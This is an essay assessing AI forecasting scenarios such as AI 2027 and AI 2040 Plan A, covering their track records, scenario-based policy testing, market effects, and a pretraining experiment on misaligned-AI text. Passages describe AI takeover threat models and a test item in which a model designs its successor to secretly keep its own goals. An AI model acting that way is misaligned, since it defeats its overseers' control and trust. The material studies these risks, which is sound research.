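Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) said a main reason for the change in April was faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. By November, all the authors expected an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed things down. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of this at somewhat less than 50 percent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

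Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice. But the story stayed the same while its authors' median forecast moved by two years and then back, so their latest forecast is a better source for a date than the story.

### What outsiders found

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, put events about one month behind the story in September 2025, though it covered the easiest predictions. In April 2026, an independent reader published a count of 53 predictions. The reader rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, a total of 27, or 51 percent. Only 4 were behind schedule, while 13 were just emerging and 9 were too early to test.

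That count can produce a much higher or lower accuracy rate. Leaving out the 22 unsettled predictions gives 27 out of 31, or 87 percent. Counting only the confirmed ones gives 14 out of 53, or 26 percent. The reader noticed that predictions about security and government tended to come true early, while predictions about AI's abilities were running late.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noticed the same thing. Its forecast of superhuman coding in about 2032 was the most cautious of those published with AI 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes several parallels between the story and real events. The closest concerns hacking. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that had also emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

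Other parallels are looser. In the story, an AI company sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" among its staff. In February 2026, the US Defense Secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. Both events involve politics and AI safety, but a company firing staff differs from a government blacklisting a company. A reader who accepts matches this broad will find plenty of them in any long story. FutureSearch says it can't measure how many of the story's details were right, and it moved its forecast by only one year, to 2031.

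*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is a useful comparison because it contains dated predictions, though it is more an argument about the coming decade than a story. A scorecard from mid-2026 covered eight of the predictions. Three were on track, including rapid growth in computing power and in spending on data centres. Two were still open, including AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and two were too early to grade.

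The scorecard marked one prediction as wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected open-weight models to fade and American companies' secret algorithms to give the United States a lasting lead. Instead, Chinese open-weight models were about three to six months behind the best closed ones. One reader objected that a gap of a few months could still matter in an arms race, and the grader agreed that the verdict depended on how broadly one read the claim.

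One clear error in eight predictions is a good rate, but this error concerns an assumption that Aschenbrenner's advice depends on. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much more closely, which would gain the United States far less if rivals could produce similar models within months. A scorecard that gives every prediction the same weight can't show this. Officials deciding whether to follow an author's advice should first work out which predictions it depends on, and then grade those.

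### Skill, luck and a fast few years

People reread *What 2026 Looks Like* because so much of it came true. If 100 people had written histories in 2021 and each had a 5 percent chance of doing well by luck, about five would now seem prescient, and people would forget the other 95. This selection effect is less of a concern for *AI 2027*, which was famous before anyone could grade it. Grading the 15 or so entries in the contest that Kokotajlo's team held would help show how well less famous authors do.

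Choosing famous predictions can also make forecasters look bad. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks 12 well-known claims about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. Five hand-picked claims prove very little, and a verdict can depend heavily on who does the grading. The website counts the prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as a miss, while the AI Futures Project judged its own claim that AIs would "function more like employees" that year to be fairly accurate.

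The predictions in a story also depend on one another. If investors put a lot of money into AI, then revenue, company valuations, data centres and computing power are all likely to rise, so whether an author foresees the investment will affect the accuracy of many predictions at once. The 53 predictions in the April count therefore amount to far fewer than 53 separate tests.

A grade also means little without a baseline, such as the score of other forecasters or a simple trend line. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups over about 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most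 accurate forecasts, but even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

This comparison is good evidence that the authors knew more than most people about where AI was going. But it covers a single period of unusually fast progress, when almost anyone who expected fast progress would look skilful. Trend lines also explain some of the accuracy. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had extended existing trends in the size of models, which anyone with the same data could have done. The story adds something only where it predicts events that the trend lines don't show, such as the chip restrictions or the assistants.

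### Does early accuracy make the ending more likely?

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should increase her trust in AI 2027. He answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He thought AI 2027 was easier to forecast because it looks fewer years ahead, but harder because it includes more technological leaps. His 2021 story took AI from predicting text to working as an agent. AI 2027 adds huge teams of agents, AI that learns continuously, new designs and an explosion in ability.

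Early accuracy should raise confidence in a story's ending only to the extent that the early events were more likely if that ending is coming than if it is not. Suppose a reader gives an AI takeover by 2030 a 10 percent chance. If rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 was twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in any other, seeing it should raise the estimate to about 18 percent. If it was equally likely in both, the estimate should stay at 10 percent, however closely events have followed the story.

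AI 2027's early record does not help in choosing between its two endings, because every accurate prediction before the endings split supports both equally.

The evidence so far mainly supports the assumption that AI can speed up AI research. There is much less evidence on whether that skill will carry over to other work, or whether a more capable AI would secretly pursue its own goals. One important prediction that affects the story's ending also missed. In the story, China's government combines the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and fear of China helps drive the race. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found no sign that the projects had been combined. But the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, not three to nine as in the story, so the pressure to race could come from domestic rivals instead.

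Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were better on what developers would build than on what companies, voters and governments would do with it. This is a further reason for caution about AI 2027. Its first half is mostly about what developers build, but its endings depend much more on whether leaders notice a danger and agree to slow down.

Officials can act on the early record without believing either ending. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence can't arrive in 2027 or if it has no fallback for a later arrival. The backcast of the testing law has the first flaw, because it has no trained evaluators until 2029.

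## Can an imagined success test a strategy for AI?

If officials try to write a plausible story in which the testing law works and can't, they may have found a gap in the law. The AI Futures Project calls this test scenario scrutiny and applied it to its own strategy in *AI 2040: Plan A*. While writing the story, the team found that it had left out an important step. But the finished story is weak evidence that the strategy would work, and the team thinks governments will probably choose a different one.

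### Asking what happens next

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* set out a method in 2025 for testing a policy by writing a story about what would happen under it, and says that many proposals for governing advanced AI fail the test. The writer describes one event, asks what happens next, and continues until the policy has succeeded or failed. The writer also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every country, company and leader has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If someone in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why.

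Some proposals are too vague to turn into a story. A politician may call for "democratic, multinational" development of human-level AI without having any particular institution in mind. Other proposals leave out what happens after the goal is reached. Many people want the United States to beat China to human-level AI, but the writer Gwern, whom the project quotes, asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, ask the United Nations to ban them, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

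An analogy can also hide a missing step in a plan. Workers displaced by earlier technologies moved into new kinds of jobs, so a government might plan to retrain people when AI can do all office work. Anyone writing a history in which this plan succeeds has to say which jobs those people take. If they take manual jobs, the writer must also say how long AI researchers need to build robots that can do those jobs too.

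A sensible policy can still miss the main danger. The project adds a hypothetical law to the AI 2027 scenario that makes companies pay for the harm their models cause. At the crucial moment, a company is using a possibly misaligned model to speed up its AI research 50-fold, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Continuing risks a loss of control, while stopping gives up the lead, and the threat of a lawsuit changes neither. The testing law helps only slightly more, because the company has not released the model.

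The project accepts that such laws may be worth passing for other reasons. It suggests that supporters of a modest policy imagine a future in which the policy matters, then ask how likely that future is and how much they had to change the expected course of events to reach it.

In a draft of the project's own scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman AI programmer. The team then realised that each country would need to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for doing so did not exist. It therefore added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story.

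An arms-control negotiator could have told the team that a treaty needs verification. The story helped mainly with timing, because it showed that the verification technology had to be ready before the pause, and the team says this changed its current priorities. But the team could solve a problem in 2029 by rewriting an earlier year, whereas a government that noticed the gap in 2029 would have to wait for the technology. Preparing it would take one or two years, according to Scott Alexander's explanation of the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

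The project acknowledges that the method has drawbacks. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, and readers can't easily tell which details its conclusions depend on or how confident the author is in each. Writing concretely can also make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. The project responds that abstract arguments leave even more confusion, but it offers no evidence for this. It adds that outside reviewers can find what the authors missed. According to the project, the biggest risk may be fixating on one path, so it advises authors to favour policies that would work in many different futures.

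### The deal in AI 2040

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not intervene. In 2029, the American president proposes that the two countries slow down together. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the steps of the deal. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Companies stop all new training but can keep running existing models. By the end of the year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of the computing power used for AI, and most of the world has joined the deal.

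Research restarts in 2030 under new rules. Companies have to reveal almost everything about how they train their models, although customers' conversations stay private. Rivals and outside auditors can then look for unsafe methods or hidden loyalties, and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Regulators also steer companies towards improving AI by adding chips instead of finding better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm.

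In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the countries pause again and use these AIs to study alignment. By 2040 they trust the AIs enough to give them control of so many institutions and machines that people could no longer shut everything down. Work towards superintelligence then resumes.

The table compares Plan A with other choices the United States could make. Eli Lifland estimated the two outcomes for each plan, assuming the country attempts it from early 2029. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors.

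| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies to buy time | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Relies on the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
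| D | Keeps racing | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the authors' odds of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also considers Plan S, an indefinite halt, and gives two reasons for preferring Plan A. The first is that a halt would almost certainly collapse at some point, perhaps restarting the race in worse conditions. The second is that a longer halt gives a secret project more time to build superintelligence. Plan A faces both dangers too, since its deal has to last eleven years. The choice between the plans therefore depends on whether supervised progress during those years would make AI safer.

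### Where does the recommendation end?

The AI Futures Project describes adopting Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. A critic can therefore ask whether the inspections would work if a president proposed the deal, or whether the American economy would grow by about 50 percent in 2032. But unlike the dates in AI 2027, these predictions can't be tested if the deal is never made.

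The boundary is also less clear than it sounds. Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries act on their incentives. But America has to stay wise long after 2029, through at least two presidential elections before 2040, and any winner could abandon the deal.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. The scenario's events in the late 2030s are therefore predictions only of what would happen if the deal survives, which by this estimate is about as likely as not.

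The project paid a consultant to criticise its drafts and asked for the remaining objections by the launch. The consultant complained that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included only because nothing better seemed feasible. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, and people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand them power in 2040. The consultant would want a far slower handover and can't tell whether the authors would too.

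Alexander's explanation supports this complaint. He says superintelligence follows soon after the handover only for "narrative flow", and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long. So the date in the title is not really part of the recommendation, although anyone who reads only the title will think it is. The consultant had advised the team to remove every date after the deal.

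The authors do label the difference in at least one place. Hamamoto reports that in 2032 each American adult receives a dividend of $45,000 from fees on computing power and robots, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. The authors call this inequality "a concession to political reality" and say they don't consider it fair. More notes like this would answer much of the complaint.

### Is the race inevitable?

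The consultant also thinks the scenario takes rivalry between the United States and China for granted. Well before superintelligence, AI could disrupt politics inside both countries. Republicans fear censorship, Democrats fear powerful technology owners, and China's leaders fear unrest. These fears might make both governments cautious without a treaty. Treating a race as the default could help cause one, because each country would have more reason to expect the other to race.

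Scenario scrutiny has this problem too. An author who checks whether every country follows its incentives will look hard for reasons to break a treaty, but may overlook the habits and domestic disputes that keep countries from acting on them. The consultant compares the authors to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly favoured a preemptive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. Von Neumann's reasoning about incentives made conflict look unavoidable, but the two superpowers never fought a nuclear war.

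Kokotajlo has since moved somewhat towards the consultant's view. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists a "domestic-first" version among the plans that might compete with the one in the story.

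The consultant's remaining objection is that the authors accept a sharp takeoff too readily. People shown today's AI test scores ten or twenty years ago would probably have expected AI to have transformed the world by now, perhaps by taking most office jobs. The consultant thinks anyone who predicts a sudden jump in AI's power should explain why this gap between test scores and real-world effects won't continue. The consultant expects AI companies to gain power gradually over the next 10 to 20 years.

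Kokotajlo rejected this criticism, replying that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted and that speeding up AI research is itself a real-world effect, probably the most important one. METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic supports his point about research, but it doesn't show whether faster research would quickly give AI, or its owners, power over everyone else. If gaining that power took 20 years, governments would have time to try national laws before making the concessions in Plan A.

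### Stated and unstated assumptions

The project published a separate supplement on the plan's assumptions, and Larsen invites others to write scenarios that vary any of them. The scenario's opening page also states several, including that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within ten years and that the leading company will not slow down enough on its own.

Larsen distinguishes a date that could slip from an assumption that the plan needs. In the story, governments are confident by January 2030 that they can prevent the theft of AI models. If they weren't confident by then, they could extend the pause, so the plan doesn't depend on that date. But it depends to some extent on governments eventually agreeing about whether they can prevent theft, because otherwise they might never agree to end the pause.

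Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* lists other assumptions behind the plan. Secret projects have to be slower, weaker and easier to detect than legal ones. Inspectors have to show continuously that a data centre isn't hiding a training run. More capable AI has to help with alignment research, and if it doesn't, an indefinite halt may be safer than Plan A.

Critics have pointed out further assumptions, mostly about politics. A reader of the project's launch announcement argued that the plan depends on American leaders accepting by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy is inseparable from competition with China. The reader also asked why a government so alarmed by AI companies wouldn't take them over. A takeover would be a popular promise in an election about AI, and it would leave no private companies to share the technology as the story describes.

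The plan also needs the consent of Canada, which would host new Chinese data centres, and Mongolia, which would host new American ones. This placement is meant to let the United States and China easily threaten each other's data centres if the deal fails. The blogger Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario treats the host countries as convenient locations instead of sovereign states. He adds that such exposed data centres might tempt a rival to strike first, or that someone might destroy them during a false alarm.

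Another reader tested the rules on research by writing a scene. In it, an Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and India's lenient regulator approves. Academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter, but standard tests don't show it, and the paper is too vague for anyone to reconstruct the method. Meanwhile, the American regulator is busy with complaints about a biased European AI, a persuasive Brazilian one and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. The scene raises the question of who decides whether a published change is dangerous, which the term "research transparency" can hide.

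Precise dates also help critics find gaps. In the story, deals with misaligned AIs serve as a third line of defence in 2035, but reliable lie detectors for AI don't arrive until 2037. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* asks why anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep their word. An undated proposal to "make deals with AI and verify its honesty" would have hidden the two-year gap.

### Stored-up computing power

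Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that Plan A could make a later takeoff much faster. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040, while regulators hold back the algorithms that could exploit it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the unused capacity to fuel, because a country that broke the deal could immediately use it for AI research.

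Davidson starts from the project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes takeoff about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two steps of ten, so a takeoff beginning in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. By 2040 there have been four such steps, so a takeoff beginning then would be 625 times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks if it began in 2033 and less than a day if it began in 2040.

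Those figures may be too high. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that some research takes time however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week, more computing power may not shorten it. The multiplier is also uncertain. Larsen's best guess is six for each tenfold increase, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 3.5 and 8. Within that range, if the same multiplier held for all four steps, a one-year takeoff would shrink to between about two hours and two and a half days. Even two and a half days would leave little time for diplomacy, so Davidson's concern depends more on whether experiments cause delays than on the exact multiplier.

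The authors knew about this danger and included the data centres in Canada and Mongolia to address it. They call the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. If one country cheats, both should lose the computing power they have built since the deal.

Davidson doubts that the victim of cheating would carry out the threatened attack. If the United States started a secret takeoff, China could attack the American data centres in Mongolia, but it would then lose its own in Canada. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents an attack. Here the attack is the punishment for cheating, so the same fear would discourage the victim from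 punishing the cheat.

China would also be weaker relative to the United States. In 2040 it has 20 percent of the world's computing power and the United States has 35 percent. If only the protected reserves survived, China would have 8 percent and the United States 80 percent, so China might prefer to join the race.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that the stored-up computing power could easily create more risk than having no slowdown. Its author still wants the extra chips because governments can monitor and defend them more easily than algorithms. They would also let companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in words people can read. Under the plan, each country would destroy its own data centres, without bombing, to stop its rival from capturing them. But China would still have to threaten the American data centres first, knowing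 what it would lose.

Davidson would start by limiting chips and allowing algorithms to improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable chips they already had. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects and that more efficient models may reason in ways people can't follow. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall. Larsen suggests that someone write a version that limits computing power, which Larsen says would be easier to enforce than the team's own.

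### From a coherent story to a likely one

The project compares a success story to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. A client can reasonably reject a builder who has no blueprint, but a blueprint alone isn't enough reason to hire one. A missing success story is still imperfect evidence against a strategy, since the author may simply lack knowledge or imagination.

The authors' own estimates show that a coherent story can be far from a likely one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year version of the plan well and follow the path in the scenario. Lifland gives 42 percent if the United States attempts Plan A. The two may disagree, but Lifland's estimate also allows for the possibility that the attempt fails, so it is the one a government needs when deciding what to do.

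Suppose both figures are right, and an attempt that goes off course has only a 10 percent chance of leading to a great future, the same chance Lifland gives to racing. A government that attempted Plan A would then have about a 38 percent chance of carrying it out well. Readers can't learn this from the story, because it describes only an attempt that succeeds.

A plan with a 38 percent chance of going well could still be the best one available. To judge that, a government needs to know how the alternatives would go wrong, but Larsen says nobody has publicly worked through the rival proposals in nearly as much depth. Plan A may look more fragile than an indefinite halt partly because it specifies countries, dates and data centres that critics can attack.

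## Do published AI scenarios reinforce the narratives they set out to test?

Publishing a scenario can change the future it describes. Readers may come to think the scenario is more likely, and people who argue about AI may adopt its terms. Investors and officials may act on it, and AI models may learn from it in training. Recent scenarios have attracted powerful readers, but there is much less evidence that they changed what those readers did. In the main experiment on AI models, text about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than text about dangerous AI.

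### Readers' beliefs

In laboratory studies, people who imagined or explained an event came to think it more likely. Reading someone else's story takes less effort than imagining one, so the effect could be weaker. But a skilled writer's story may also be more vivid than what a student in a study makes up in a few minutes, which could make the effect stronger.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested shorter texts in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more.

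This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems AI already causes. But a legislature can act on fewer problems than voters can care about. If it has time for only one AI bill, it may drop a bill on biased hiring software to pass one on dangerous models, even if voters want both.

A headline also takes seconds to read and has no plot. A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of three texts: AI 2027, a scenario with slower progress, or an unrelated article. It would then ask them for probabilities immediately and again a few weeks later.

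In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 for readers who had taken its dates as certain. The note doesn't show how many readers had made that mistake, or whether they already believed in an early date before reading the story.

### What the vice president took from AI 2027

According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read AI 2027, including the US vice president, JD Vance. In the scenario, Vance wins the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* that the authors were very unsure about that outcome and went with their best guess.

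In May 2025, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027." Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on, leaving Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

One critic of AI 2027 took this answer as a sign that the scenario had failed, because Vance still seemed more worried about China than about AI. A defender was encouraged that Vance didn't dismiss a pause outright. But American officials had been preoccupied with competition from China for over a decade, so Vance might have given the same answer without reading the scenario. The interview shows that AI 2027 reached someone with power, but to show that it influenced him, we would need to know what he thought beforehand or find a decision he made because of it.

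AI 2027's effect on the terms of debate is easier to see. Supporters and critics have spent more than a year asking whether AI is ahead of the scenario or behind it. Asking this helps hold its authors to account, but it also means accepting that AI development follows a schedule.

Critics also object to how prominent the race with China is. In the story, only the American company's AI has a chance of being aligned, so readers could easily conclude that making AI safe and beating China are the same task. A government that believed this would be reluctant to slow down. Critics later made a similar objection to the race assumptions in AI 2040.

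Sun mentions a broader complaint from Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, who argue that AI 2027 makes doom seem inevitable and obscures how much people could do to prevent it. She also mentions the computer scientist Ben Recht, who thinks that forecasts of this kind pass off advocacy as evidence. Sun is sceptical of many of the predictions, but she defends the format against these critics because she thinks new styles of writing can shock people into considering a wider range of futures.

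### Was AI 2027 an investor pitch?

The leading company in AI 2027 is the fictional OpenBrain. One critic reads the story as a version of OpenAI's business plan, partly because of the slowdown ending. OpenBrain benefits in that ending because the president effectively shuts down the most advanced AI projects of five rival American companies and sells it most of their computing power.

The race ending weakens the story as a pitch, however, because OpenBrain's AI kills nearly everyone. A company could still use only the earlier chapters, in which AI becomes enormously valuable and the leader pulls away from its rivals.

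AI 2027 describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, it denies being an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". This settles what was intended, but people can use a story in ways its authors would hate.

Kokotajlo told Sun he was worried that AI companies would put AI 2027 in their presentations to investors, raise more money and go faster. He also worried that they might cite it when cutting corners on safety, on the grounds that China or a less careful company would otherwise win. He was not describing a case he knew of.

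He offered two defences. The first was that companies that want to go faster will find a justification anyway, so AI 2027 makes little difference to their behaviour or fundraising. The second was that the public needs to know where AI is heading to change course. The first defence is more convincing for companies than for investors. A company's managers may already have decided to race, but a good story could sway an investor who is still choosing between an AI company and a supermarket chain. An investor's notes or a company's presentation citing AI 2027 would be some evidence for the charge, and an investor who put in more money because of it would be stronger evidence.

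### A memo from June 2028

A financial scenario published in February 2026 makes effects on behaviour easier to look for, because share prices reflect what investors do each day. Citrini Research, a small financial research firm, wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* with Alap Shah as a memo dated June 2028. In the scenario, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent by then and American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, according to the summary in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

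The cause is a spiral in which companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose revenue and replace more of their staff. Formerly well-paid people stop paying their mortgages. Software companies default on their loans because their customers can now use AI to write the same programs themselves.

The memo also describes the ruin of DoorDash, the largest American food delivery company. AI makes it so easy to write a delivery app that dozens of rivals appear within weeks and attract drivers by giving them 90 to 95 percent of the delivery fee.

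The authors were optimistic about AI's progress and wanted to test an assumption of their own, so they asked whether investors might lose money even if that optimism proved right. Their preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction".

They published it on Sunday 22 February. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by about 1 percent, and shares in several of the companies and industries in the memo fell much further. The figures below come from Nazareth's *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*, SiliconANGLE (2026) and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

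| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Connection with the memo | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Rival apps take its drivers | A new tariff on imports |
| American Express | 7.2% | High earners lose their jobs and spend less | A new tariff on imports |
| KKR and Ares, which invest in private companies | 8.9% and 7.0% | Software companies default on their debts | Blue Owl, a similar firm, had restricted withdrawals |
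| A fund of software companies | 4.8% | Customers write their own software | Software shares had been falling for months |
| IBM | 13.1% | AI threatens software companies in general | Anthropic said its AI could modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers |

IBM's fall was the largest but is the weakest evidence of the memo's influence, because Anthropic's announcement directly concerned IBM's business. DoorDash's fall is better evidence, because the memo had just described DoorDash's collapse in detail and a tariff on imports is an odd reason to sell a food delivery company so heavily.

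Even so, Nazareth reports that traders were already selling any company that AI seemed at all likely to displace. The memo may have affected which shares they sold that day more than whether they sold.

The timing doesn't settle the question. Sosnick (2026) noted in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before fears about AI spread from software to financial companies. The tariff and the memo were both public before trading began, so neither fully explains the delay. Perhaps many traders first read the memo that morning.

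Most of the fall in software shares came before the memo was published. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026) reports that these shares lost almost 30 percent between October 2025 and February 2026. *Technology is rain* (Gouws, 2026) reports that the software fund reached its low on the Monday after the memo came out and had gained more than 10 percent by 19 March. If the memo did frighten investors into selling software shares, many of them soon returned.

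Accounts of the day differ in how much they blame the memo. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) attributes a 1.7 percent fall in the Dow, another share index, to the memo, but also mentions tariffs as a factor. The economist Paul Krugman was more cautious, writing in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo contained no new facts and "may have played a role", at a time when investors were also nervous about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. He compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already on edge. Krugman's caution seems right, since nobody can observe how the market would have moved that Monday without the memo.

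Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, similarly thought the memo had set off worries that investors already had, according to Fahrutdinov's *“Alchemist” who earned 200%*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. He was surprised by the reaction and said he would not have made the memo free if he had expected it. Citrini had not bet against DoorDash or American Express, so it did not stand to profit directly when their shares fell.

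Frightened investors might have helped make the memo come true by withdrawing money from lenders. Selling DoorDash shares doesn't help anyone build a rival app, but withdrawals from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, leave the funds with less to lend. BIS reports that these funds had lent over $500 billion to subscription software companies by the end of 2025. A software company that can't renew its loan may default even though its customers have stayed, and the default would then look like confirmation of the memo. Withdrawals did increase in early 2026, but Blue Owl had restricted them before the memo appeared.

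The memo also prompted people to look for its weaknesses. Within four days, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent on a year earlier. He also argued that replacing office workers would require far more computing power, which would raise its price, and that companies would stop replacing people once AI cost more than they did.

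Krugman accepted that AI might ruin some industries, but argued that lower prices would leave everyone else with more money to spend. He said total spending would fall only if the people and companies that lost out had so much debt that they cut their spending by far more than others increased theirs, and he saw no evidence of that. The memo's scenario therefore depends on an assumption about debt, and anyone worried about the scenario could watch how much debt the most exposed households and companies have. The memo spread a frightening story, but it also led critics to identify this assumption.

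### AI models that read about AI

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, including stories about AI. A model trained on stories in which AI deceives people might learn that AIs behave this way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch with different text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading models have. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. They trained two more with invented documents added, about 1 percent of the training text, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

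They then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, based on a passage in AI 2027, the model had to design its successor and choose whether the successor would follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

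| Training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by six percentage points in the situations they described and not at all in others. The documents about aligned AI lowered it greatly in both. In many of the documents about aligned AI, the AI considered a harmful action and decided against it, so an author may be able to describe the danger without teaching bad behaviour.

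Removing text about AI also helped, but this doesn't show that takeover stories were the cause. The filter removed about 9 percent of the original training text, including neutral and favourable discussions of AI as well as frightening ones.

The researchers next trained the models to be helpful and safe, as AI companies do before releasing a product. After this training, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned answer less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier for the later training to correct. But when they added this text only near the end of the initial training, some of the harmful effect remained after the later training.

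The experiment has important limits. It tested models on choosing between two written answers, which is much easier than carrying out a long task in which deception might help. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training several times, so some of the six-point difference may be chance. Their safety training was also simpler than what leading companies use.

They added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) about misaligned AI, equivalent to 110,000 future histories of 50,000 tokens each. So they also did not measure the effect of a single scenario. A famous scenario inspires articles, arguments and imitations, but it would need a great many of them to reach 5.5 billion tokens.

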